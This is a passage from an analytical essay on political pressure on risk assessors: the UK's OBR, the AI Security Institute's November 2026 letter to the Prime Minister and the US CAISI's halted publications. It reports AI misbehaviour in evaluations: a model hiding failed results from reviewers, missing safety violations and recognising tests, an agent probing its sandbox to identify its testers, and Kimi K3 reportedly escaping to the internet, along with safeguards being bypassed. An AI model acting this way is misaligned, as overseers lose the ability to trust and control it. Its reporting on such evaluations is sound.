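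The OBR has also been too optimistic. For years after the financial crisis it expected productivity growth to return to something like its old rate, which did not happen. In November 2025 it cut its assumption about future productivity growth again, from 1.3% to 1.0% a year. Many independent economists had made the same mistake, so a forecaster can be too optimistic without any pressure from ministers. It is hard to say whether the OBR has done better than the Treasury would have, because each period included shocks that no one could reasonably have put in a three-year budget forecast. The Treasury's later record includes the crash of 2008, and the OBR's includes a pandemic and the energy crisis of 2022.

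Recent disputes show more about pressure. In September 2022 the chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, had no power to change the OBR's numbers, so he announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without a forecast, although the OBR had offered to prepare one. Investors sold British government bonds, partly because of the missing forecast, and Kwarteng lost his job three weeks later. A 2024 law requires the Treasury to ask for a forecast before announcing very large measures, and lets the OBR produce one if the Treasury doesn't ask.

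The OBR also depends on the Treasury for information. In October 2024 it reported that, before the previous government's Budget that March, Treasury officials had not told it about some £9.5 billion of pressure on departments' spending. Jeremy Hunt, the chancellor at the time of that Budget, objected to how the OBR had conducted and published the review. *Fiscal forecast errors* (Merola and Pérez, 2013) described a similar weakness in international bodies. It examined deficit forecasts for 15 European countries from 1999 to 2007 and found signs that the Commission and the OECD had absorbed some of the governments' political bias. Their staff knew less than the finance ministries, and picked up the bias when they tried to learn from official figures.

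In late 2025 the OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, sent MPs the dates and contents of the forecasts it had given the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, before her Budget. Her opponents used them to argue that she had exaggerated the shortfall in the public finances. Hughes resigned a few days later, but over the OBR's accidental online release of its Budget report before Reeves's speech. This was a serious failure for which a chair might be expected to resign, so his departure should not be treated as a punishment for candour.

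Politicians can also get round an independent forecaster by choosing what it has to assume. Frankel gives the example of American tax cuts with false expiry dates. The Congressional Budget Office had to base its forecasts on the law as written, so they showed a limited loss of revenue, even though the politicians responsible said openly that they would extend the cuts.

### Dangers with no yearly outcome

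The direction of the bias probably carries over to warnings about pandemics or AI systems that escape human control. Economic forecasters often leaned towards what suited their ministers, even in democracies where anyone could later check the forecast against the outcome. Officials who assess rarer dangers, and whose judgments nobody can check, are unlikely to be free of it.

The size of the bias in economic forecasts does not carry over to horizon scanning, and nobody could measure the bias for a rare danger. Suppose the British planners' figure of 3% a year for a pandemic was right, but a more timid unit had written 1%. There would still be a 54% chance of twenty years passing without a pandemic, so the lower figure would more likely than not go uncorrected for that long. Twenty years without a pandemic would even appear to support the lower figure, because the chance of that happening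 would be 82% if the true figure were 1%.

Optimism may be worse when outcomes are so remote, since in Frankel's data it grew with the length of the forecast. But ministers have less reason to interfere with an estimate of pandemic risk than with a growth forecast, unless the estimate embarrasses them. A growth forecast determines how much a government can promise to spend this year, while an estimate of pandemic risk usually commits it to very little.

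Independence might also help AI institutes less than it helps fiscal councils. If Metz and colleagues are right, councils improve forecasts because the public repeatedly sees who was wrong. Legal protection like the OBR's could stop a minister from dismissing the head of an AI institute over an unwelcome finding, but it would not provide yearly results against which the public could check the institute's predictions. Some of the institutes' work is easier to check. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, publishes measured trends in what AI models can do, and outsiders can see later whether those trends continued.

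Comparing a government's forecast with other forecasts can reveal bias before the outcome is known. Frankel and Schreger (2016), in *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, found that when a government's forecast was much more optimistic than private ones, it was also more likely to turn out too optimistic. The same test could work for a rare danger if outsiders had enough information to make their own estimates without relying on the government's.

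## Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is much like the embedded units in the earlier cases, because ministers control its budget and remit, although outsiders can check the trends it measures. It also depends on AI companies, since it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. AISI therefore has reasons to avoid offending both ministers and AI companies.

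In November 2026 the institute's directors nevertheless wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. His office published the letter the next day. The warning was stark, but it also suited Burnham.

### Inside the science ministry

AISI dates from November 2023, when Rishi Sunak's government hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Its website describes it as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but by September 2026 the AI minister worked for the Cabinet Office and a new department covering business, science and trade. No law protects AISI from ministers in the way the 2011 Act protects the Office for Budget Responsibility.

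*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that the latest Budget provided £500 million for testing the most advanced AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. AISI will receive only part of this money, and the announcement does not give its share.

Ministers also decide what AISI studies. In February 2025 they changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and told it to concentrate on security risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech. That choice ruled out any warning AISI might have given on those subjects, though ministers did at least announce it. The new focus still allowed work on the risk that people lose control of AI. Peter Kyle, then science secretary, told Parliament in a letter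 that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

AISI's leadership overlaps with the government it advises. Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026, when she stepped back from these full-time jobs for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced her new posts as AISI's vice-chair and as security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce.

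According to the access theory, this kind of closeness is desirable because somebody who works for both can take a worrying test result straight to the Prime Minister. But the adviser's job also involved promoting the industry. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thanked Leung for building up AISI and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages companies to build data centres. Anyone who holds both jobs may have to weigh a bad result against policies they helped to make. There is no evidence that Leung ever softened a test result.

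### How fast the models improve

AISI publishes many of its measurements in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which first appeared in December 2025. One of them is the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete unaided, measured by the time a human expert would need.

To estimate a trend of this kind, testers give successive models tasks of known length and find the longest that each can complete reliably. They then compare those lengths with the models' release dates. Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that AISI at first found the length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, newer models had cut the doubling time to under five months, and AISI says the strongest models released since then are improving even faster.

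If task length doubles every eight months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, in a year. If it doubles every five months, the factor is 2^(12/5), or about 5.3. AISI estimated a doubling time of under five months, which implies a factor above 5.3. The table applies these rates to a hypothetical model that can complete one-hour tasks today, and includes a four-month doubling time to illustrate a further acceleration.

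| Doubling time | Task length after one year | Task length after two years | Time until the length reaches 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 hours | 8 hours | 43 months |
| 5 months | 5.3 hours | 28 hours | 27 months |
| 4 months | 8 hours | 64 hours | 21 months |

A department that planned its defences around the older estimate would expect models to manage a full day's work in two years. At the newer rate, they would reach that point in fifteen months and could manage three and a half days' work after two years.

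The doubling time is sensitive to a few measurements, however. If testers find that task length has grown from one hour to eight in fifteen months, it has doubled three times, or once every five months. If they have overrated the newest model and it can manage only four-hour tasks, the length has doubled twice, or once every seven and a half months, which is close to the older estimate. Fast progress in later models makes such a mistake less likely. Tests also differ from real attacks, in which somebody may be defending the network.

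A published trend is harder to soften than prose. If AISI had kept quoting a doubling time of eight months when its tests pointed to five, other researchers running similar tests might have noticed. But a doubling time describes only the models. It does not show whether hospitals or government departments could withstand an attack by one, and governments have been reluctant to publish findings of that sort.

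### The letter of 29 November

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham with two main concerns. The first was that AI companies increasingly use their models to build the next ones. If this continues, models might eventually improve themselves without human involvement, known as recursive self-improvement. The letter said this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

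*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives two of the figures behind this concern. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. The second figure measures how heavily OpenAI uses its agents, not how much they discovered. AISI had to get both figures from the companies, much as the Office for Budget Responsibility relies on the Treasury for information about departments' spending.

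The second concern was that developers do not know how to control what they are building. The directors told Burnham that no known method can ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They said existing safety techniques had "significant limitations" and there was "no reliable evidence" that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

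The two concerns make each other worse. If AI systems take over more of the research, progress may speed up just as people become less able to monitor it. The directors said they "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could outrun human oversight, with potentially serious harm.

The letter's heavy hedging seems honest, though such hedging can be a sign of self-censorship, because it applies to a forecast about technology that does not yet exist. The statement that nobody has a reliable method of control today is not hedged, at least as quoted. More timid writers would probably have hedged that too, or listed the limitations as topics for further research.

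### A warning the Prime Minister wanted

On a favourable reading, an embedded unit did what the dependence theory says such units avoid. Two officials signed a blunt warning to the head of the government that employs them, and it was published within a day. The government had taken fifteen months to publish its science office's first full AI scenarios, and four years to publish the official report on Exercise Cygnus. The warning was also awkward for a government that hopes AI will bring growth, and for the companies whose models AISI needs.

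The order of events supports a less flattering reading. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on Saturday 28 November. The letter from the AI Security Institute (2026) is dated Sunday. On Monday he quoted it to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister, while calling for an international agreement on AI. His office published a news story about his proposals at 3.14pm, and the letter went up on the government's website about ten minutes later, at Burnham's request.

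The letter was useful to Burnham, who wants the G20, which Britain will lead in 2027, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Its four principles are that people must be able to control AI, developers must be open about its risks, independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI must serve the public good. A warning that AI might escape control made the compact more urgent. Burnham also gave AISI a larger role, including drafting international standards and helping other countries test models, so the institute stood to gain from his plan.

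The timing also helped, because Burnham was unlikely to want a reassuring letter. A cyberattack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before, and he said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. He told the MPs that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

The directors' stated uncertainty and AISI's earlier work both count against the idea that it exaggerated to please Burnham. Advisers can err in that direction, as the American intelligence chiefs who overstated threats in 1969 and 2002 show. But AISI had published the eight-month doubling time while Keir Starmer was Prime Minister, and in June 2026, a month before Burnham took office, it had helped the Government Office for Science write scenarios that included existential harm from AI. Burnham also read the directors' expression of uncertainty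 aloud to the committee, although his office left it out of the news story.

The letter was probably sincere, but it is weak evidence of willingness to warn, because a timid institute might also have sent it to a Prime Minister who was about to call for action. It does show that AISI's directors could state the danger plainly, and that nobody forced them to soften the warning beyond recognition before release.

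Thirteen months earlier, according to press reports, Number 10 had stopped the release of an equally bleak assessment of ecosystem collapse. The outcome differed this time because the Prime Minister had changed and the warning supported what Burnham wanted to do, not because of any new rule on publication. If Burnham had disliked the letter, he might have kept it private.

### Findings that companies would rather not read

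AISI has repeatedly published results that reflect badly on AI companies. In May 2024, under Sunak's government, it reported that simple tricks could get round the safeguards of the models it had tested. It identified the models only by colour, so no company suffered much embarrassment. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* argued that in any other industry a product that failed such tests would face a recall. This is a complaint about the response to the finding, which AISI had published but had no power to act on.

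The AI Security Institute (AISI) now names the models it evaluates. Its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a significant improvement in simulated multi-step cyberattacks. Ministers were willing to pass on that kind of message. In April 2026 Kendall, then science secretary, and Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister, told business leaders in *AI cyber threats* that new models were learning to find weaknesses that once only rare experts could find (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026).

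A company may not mind a report that its model is dangerously capable, because customers also learn from it that the model is powerful. Results about a model's honesty are less flattering. According to Faisal, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers. When Astra reviewed transcripts containing known safety violations, it missed them in 19% of cases. This rose to 51% when Astra could also read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

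Astra also suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so by publishing this figure AISI gave readers a reason to doubt some of its own favourable results.

AISI has also disclosed a failure of its own. In April 2026 it described how an AI agent confined to a test environment had worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity, despite measures to prevent this.

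AISI reports that embarrassed ministers are much harder to find. The directors' warnings, as Burnham and the press quoted them, concern AI models and the companies' methods, and do not include a judgement on whether British law or government departments are ready. That judgement came from MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Eleven days before the date on the letter, their *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's rules for AI, including the lack of any power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

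One explanation is that AISI's job is to test models, not to grade policy. The Office for Budget Responsibility is similarly limited, because the law bars it from considering alternative policies. AISI's staff may also give ministers blunt criticism in private, or may have learned to avoid the subject, and outsiders cannot tell which.

Outsiders also don't know what AISI holds back. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. AISI has good reason to keep the details secret, at least until the developer has fixed the problem, because criminals could use them. But secrecy would also hide a finding that AISI had withheld to stay on good terms with a company. No such case has come to light, but there is no routine process that would reveal one.

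### Testing by permission

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so it relies on what Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the goodwill of the developers. Industry could therefore capture AISI without applying improper pressure. If a company gave AISI early access to a model, read a damaging report and was slower to share its next model, AISI's staff would have to consider whether a strongly worded finding now was worth losing several tests later. Rovner described intelligence chiefs making the same calculation about access to presidents.

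AISI can lose access to new models quickly, as it did in September 2026. It had worked with its American counterpart, for example on a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. But that month the White House asked the leading American developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, according to a Politico report that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. AISI regained access after 17 days. The Financial Times had also reported that Anthropic was withholding its latest model from the institute. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised this with Burnham in the Commons.

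Neither account suggests that a company was punishing AISI for something it had published. The White House request points to a dependence that the usual arguments about capture overlook. Most of the strongest models come from American companies, so the US government can restrict what AISI can examine. Even if its staff are willing to warn, AISI cannot warn about a model it has never seen.

Companies may find it hard to put pressure on AISI by threatening to withdraw access. AISI's tests find flaws that developers want to fix, and its technical staff are among the best in any government. A company that shut AISI out after a critical report would also have to explain why, probably after a question in Parliament. AISI's published criticism of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also suggests that the institute was not trying to please the company.

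The MPs admired AISI's work but thought that voluntary cooperation could not guarantee it, and they listed the lack of statutory powers over access among their ten gaps. Companies do not have to provide models before release, disclose incidents, or act when AISI considers a model less safe than they do. The last of these matters most for uptake, because a company can disagree with AISI's warning and release the model anyway. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who consider AISI highly effective, would rather it relied less on early access and did more to support British testing firms and research into new risks.

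In October 2026 Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked whether AISI was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. A month earlier, in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee that wrote the report on AI rules, had rebuked de Zoete for taking almost two months to answer MPs who wanted to meet the institute, and for then offering a date when they would be away. The delay fell over the summer and may have been just poor administration. But it made AISI harder to reach for MPs, who are the most obvious audience for a warning that ministers do not want.

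Career prospects can also make AISI's staff dependent on AI companies, though less directly. AISI pays less than the private sector, so some of its researchers could earn more at the companies whose models they test, and might not want to antagonise them. Former government figures have made similar moves. Sunak became a senior adviser to Anthropic, and the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* records that he had taken numerous decisions affecting AI companies while in office. A letter on UK Parliament's committee pages expressed concern that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, had accepted a global lobbying role. Neither appointment is evidence that AISI changed a finding, but both show its staff that a career in AI policy can lead to such jobs.

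AISI is due to publish details of its proposed international standards before G20 representatives meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Companies may find it harder to welcome a standard that their current models fail than a general warning about AI, which they can agree with without changing anything they do.

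## The US centre that tests AI models

In June 2026, five months before AISI's directors sent their warning to Andy Burnham, the White House reportedly told AISI's American counterpart to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. The centre has since released three assessments of Chinese models and none of American models.

### From safety institute to standards centre

Joe Biden's administration created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month Britain founded its own. The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency in the Commerce Department. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested two American models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, according to Longterm Wiki.

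In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Donald Trump's commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", as Mitchell reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The centre went on testing models, although observers had expected it to switch from making AI safe to speeding up its development, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

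CAISI's published evaluations were now about Chinese models. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told CAISI to study how closely these models followed the Communist Party's line, and to publish the results "as appropriate". That September, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four leading American models on 19 benchmarks. The American models did better on nearly all of them. The DeepSeek models repeated inaccurate party narratives four times as often as the American ones, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*.

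### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI and removed him after four days. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House had only then realised he had worked for Anthropic. The government was already in a dispute with the company, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose".

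As far as anyone has reported, Burns lost the job because of his former employer, not a test result. But his removal showed CAISI's staff that the White House would intervene in a small technical office over a link to a company it disliked.

Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, replaced him. CAISI expanded its work with AI companies in early May, and Fall called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential. The same month, the Commerce Department took down the part of its website describing CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

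### The June order and the halt

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. It made three bodies responsible for a classified process to measure models' cyber abilities: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. They also decide which models are powerful enough for the process to cover, and the NSA's director decides when to share results with developers and researchers. Companies may volunteer a model for testing up to 30 days before its wider release.

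CAISI was not one of the three, although it already tested models for the same abilities. CISA was poorly equipped to take on the work. The Brennan Center reports that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

A week later, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. CAISI could still test models and share the results inside government. Some officials objected that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman told the newspaper only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

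Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary. *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* reports that Johnson could get no further details from the department. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director three weeks earlier, took over as acting head.

### What has come out since June

An Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), overstated the change when it said the centre had "stopped publishing its research". In early December, NIST's website listed three assessments released after the reported halt. The table shows them alongside the three best-documented evaluations from CAISI's first year.

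| Model | Published or tested | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek models | September 2025 | Behind American models in performance and security |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Tested November 2025 | The best Chinese model at its release, but behind the American leaders |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind the American leaders |
| GLM-5.2 | 17 July 2026 | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release |
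| Kimi K3, jointly with AISI | 23 July 2026 | A weaker attacker than the best American models, but its safeguards did not stop it from trying |
| GLM-5.3 | 17 September 2026 | The most cyber-capable open-weight model |

Anybody can download and run an open-weight model. The last three reports came out within a hundred days of the halt, so CAISI published on Chinese models more frequently after the instruction than before it. Either the instruction never covered Chinese models or officials made exceptions for them. CAISI has also released guidance on handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much a model adds to what people could do without it.

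NIST's list contains no separate assessment of an American model since June 2026. It also contains none for the period between June 2025 and the halt, during which CAISI's evaluations included American models only for comparison. The imbalance therefore predates the instruction by about a year. The halt may have prevented CAISI from correcting it, since the centre had just expanded its testing agreements with American companies.

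### The assessment of Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. CAISI and AISI published their joint findings on 23 July in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). This gave network defenders a few days' notice before anyone could download the model.

The first test used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Each model was told about a flaw and tried to turn it into a working attack, in stages from a simple crash to running any code on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but never reached the final stage. The most capable models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

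In the second test, models attacked a simulated company network of about twenty machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly twenty hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, did so six and seven times.

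One success in ten is worrying because an attacker can try again. If the true success rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 65% (1 − 0.9^10). On a real network, failed attempts might alert defenders, but the simulated network had none. CAISI and AISI concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access.

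These figures also contain a warning about American models, which were much better at carrying out attacks than the Chinese model under review. But the text does not name the American models, and the testers had switched off the models' safeguards to measure their maximum capability. The versions on sale have safeguards, and the public could learn from an assessment of an American model whether those safeguards hold. AISI has published such findings about named models.

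### Is the centre warning selectively?

The release of findings has been selective, and it suits the administration. Trump wants the United States to beat China in AI, so he would welcome a report that a Chinese model is unsafe more than one that an American company's safeguards fail.

The bias comes partly from CAISI's mandate, which NIST describes in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page titled with the centre's newest name. Staff are to assess the capabilities of both American and foreign systems, but the mandate mentions backdoors and "covert, malicious behavior" only in connection with adversaries' systems. The centre must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which gives it a reason to be careful about sharing evidence against American models with foreign regulators.

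CAISI also has a good security reason to concentrate on open-weight models. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) points out that users can remove the safeguards from these models, and no company can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Defenders therefore need a public warning. If CAISI finds a flaw in a closed American model, it can privately tell the developer, who can repair it.

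CAISI's assessments of Chinese models included unwelcome news for an administration that wants American dominance, so they were not pure propaganda. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the overall ability of an American model from the previous December and the cyber ability of one from February. That put GLM-5.2 roughly six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber, compared with the eight months CAISI had reported for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

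The administration also acted against dangerous American models. It temporarily blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable using export controls, and delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's technology days before that technology went offline. CAISI therefore probably has unpublished findings about American models, though nobody has identified a finished report that officials suppressed.

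### The case for secrecy

The reported reason for the halt was concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Publication might increase these risks. If a report showed that a model writes working attacks and that its safeguards fail, criminals would know which model to use. They could also learn how to get round the safeguards from a detailed account of the tests. The NSA's tests may also rely on software flaws that the agency wants to keep secret.

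These are strong reasons to withhold methods and unfixed flaws, but weaker reasons to withhold scores and conclusions. Anthropic announced its finding that Mythos Preview could build sophisticated attacks by itself, but restricted access to the model. The trusted defenders given access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

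The argument also fits poorly with what CAISI has published. The reports it released cover open-weight models, and attackers can exploit those reports most easily because they can download the models and nobody can cut off their access. Secrecy would have protected little with GLM-5.3, because Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic tested the model themselves and found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with the model's Chinese developer and had an interest in publishing that result, but attackers could have discovered the weakness just as easily.

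Because CAISI keeps its results on American models secret, outsiders also can't take the lack of a published warning as a sign that a model is safe. CAISI might have found a problem and not published it. Officials with access to the classified results may know more, but a hospital or a foreign government choosing an American model does not.

### Objections from both parties

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. He asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". Budd (2026) supported the government's efforts to protect critical systems and wanted the NSA to work with CAISI, but argued that secrecy would hurt American research because companies and independent testers build on open findings. He also valued CAISI's reports on DeepSeek for helping businesses avoid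 unsafe Chinese products.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August to ask why officials had removed CAISI's directors, taken down the details of its testing agreements and blocked its reports (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He accused the White House of ousting Fall as well as Burns, although elsewhere in the letter he wrote that Fall had resigned. He also cited a report that Kimi K3 had escaped from an outside tester's closed environment and reached the internet.

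Khanna's most specific complaint was that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, which the president's own plan had asked it to publish. The omission doesn't help an administration that wants to discredit Chinese models, so political convenience alone cannot explain it. For Kimi K3, the reason may be that the testers had about a week and ran only a selection of cyber tests.

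The two politicians agreed that CAISI should publish more, but both wrote mainly about China. Khanna's question about blocked reports could cover American models, but neither he nor Budd specifically asked for an assessment of one. If Congress had received everything they emphasised, the public might have learned more about Chinese propaganda but still very little about the safeguards on American models.

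### A new name and a closer White House

On 29 September Trump ordered officials to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it gained no new powers. It still depends on voluntary agreements with developers, and its mandate limits it to leading unclassified evaluations. The June order gives the classified cyber tests to others.

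The centre's regular budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's (ABC News, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). A government loan raised the total to about $15 million for 2026. In July the Commerce Department expected to announce a new director within weeks, but the centre still had no permanent one on 8 November.

By then officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to an office in the White House, two former officials told the Associated Press. Critics feared that the White House might mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that a closer connection could bring the centre more attention and money.

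The summer's events partly support both sides. Fall received a briefing on Mythos and held technical meetings with Anthropic, but Transformer found that his office had little influence on the decision to restrict the company's models. Better access to the White House might have helped. But the White House also gave the instruction to stop publishing, and staff who report to it may find the next such instruction harder to resist.

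### Officials or staff?

The clearest failure came at the release stage, when senior officials told CAISI to stop publishing. Whatever it has learned about American models since then has stayed inside government. The centre's choice of topics is also a weakness, because its published evaluations had concentrated on China since 2025 and its mandate directs more scrutiny at foreign systems. Uptake also looks poor in the Mythos case, where others made the decision with little regard for the centre's tests. Outsiders cannot see the drafting and clearance stages.

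There is little evidence that the staff themselves became less willing to warn. They kept testing after the halt, according to two people familiar with the centre's work. In the Kimi K3 assessment, they stated plainly that the model's safeguards had failed, though a US agency risks little by criticising a Chinese company.

Some signs are less reassuring. The former officials who spoke to the Associated Press asked for anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. Timidity could explain the difference, but CAISI also has less than a third of AISI's staff and may have reported its findings privately.

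The departures could matter more over time if the staff most willing to write an unwelcome report are also the most likely to leave. Nobody has published evidence of this. If Congress obtained an unpublished assessment of an American model, it could check whether staff had written about that model as plainly as they wrote about Kimi K3.

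## Rules that could protect an AI institute's freedom to warn

White House officials could reportedly halt CAISI's assessments with an instruction because no law required the centre to publish them. Britain's AISI has no legal duty to publish either. Reformers can copy rules that already protect economists, diplomats and climate advisers, but most of these rules cover only one or two of the five stages at which a warning can fail.

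### Protecting the institute and its head

A founding law sets out what an institute must study and who appoints its leaders. Ministers then need a vote in parliament to close it or change its subject, so the law mainly protects the choice of topic. AISI had no such protection in February 2025, when ministers removed bias and freedom of speech from its work just by announcing the change. The Office for Budget Responsibility is the best evidence that a statute helps, because in 2022 a chancellor could avoid asking it for a forecast but could not rewrite one.

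A law doesn't guarantee funding, however. Congress created its Office of Technology Assessment by statute in 1972, with a board drawn equally from both parties. In 1995 a new Republican majority ended the office's funding without repealing the Act, and about 140 staff lost their jobs. An endowment like Sitra's would protect against this, though few finance ministries would agree to one. Statutes also become outdated. A remit written in 2023 might have covered only the dangers of chatbots, and AISI could then have needed an amendment to study agents that act unaided.

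A fixed term makes it harder to punish a director for a blunt report, which helps when reports are being drafted and cleared. CAISI lost one director after four days and the next after three months. But a fixed term gives little protection if the government can cut it short. The head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics serves a four-year term by law. In August 2025 Donald Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer about eighteen months into hers, hours after the bureau reported weak job growth. Britain's rule for its budget office is much stronger, because the chancellor needs the consent of a committee of MPs to dismiss the office's leaders. Such a rule also makes a poor director hard to remove, and an AI institute can fall behind quickly under one.

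### Getting the warning out

A duty to publish on set dates protects release and, to some extent, clearance. Officials can still press for changes to a passage, but they can't quietly drop a report that readers are expecting. New Zealand's law on long-term briefings, for example, survived the change of government in 2023, since a second round of briefings appeared through 2025, according to Ross Dawson's survey of foresight bodies, *Government Foresight Programs Around the World* (2026).

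AI companies release models at irregular intervals, so an institute's deadline for publishing would have to be set from each release rather than at fixed dates. Even a public list of every model tested, marked where the findings are secret, would help outsiders interpret CAISI's silence about American models. The duty to publish would need an exemption for details that help attackers, and ministers would be tempted to stretch it. Authors may also soften a text if they know it must be published.

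Reporting to parliament gives an institute readers whom ministers don't control, which helps get its warnings released and taken up. But those readers have to be interested, and the Finnish parliament spent eight minutes on Sitra's last annual report. Secret findings could go to a small group such as Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members see classified material, although the Prime Minister can keep passages out of its published reports. Parliaments can also dislike an institute's work, and the US Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which reported to it.

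Unlike these rules, a dissent channel helps an analyst whose manager tones down a finding, because it lets staff record an objection and send it to somebody senior. The US State Department has had one since 1971. Diplomats write to the secretary of state's policy planning staff, who must reply, and the rules forbid reprisals. In July 2021, 23 diplomats in Kabul used it to warn that the Afghan government could fall soon after American troops left. The message reached the secretary, Antony Blinken, but Kabul fell a month later and the evacuation was chaotic. Members of Congress could read the text only after Congress threatened to hold Blinken in contempt. The channel let the diplomats send their warning without clearance, but it did not help make the warning public. Staff may also doubt that a ban on reprisals protects their chances of promotion.

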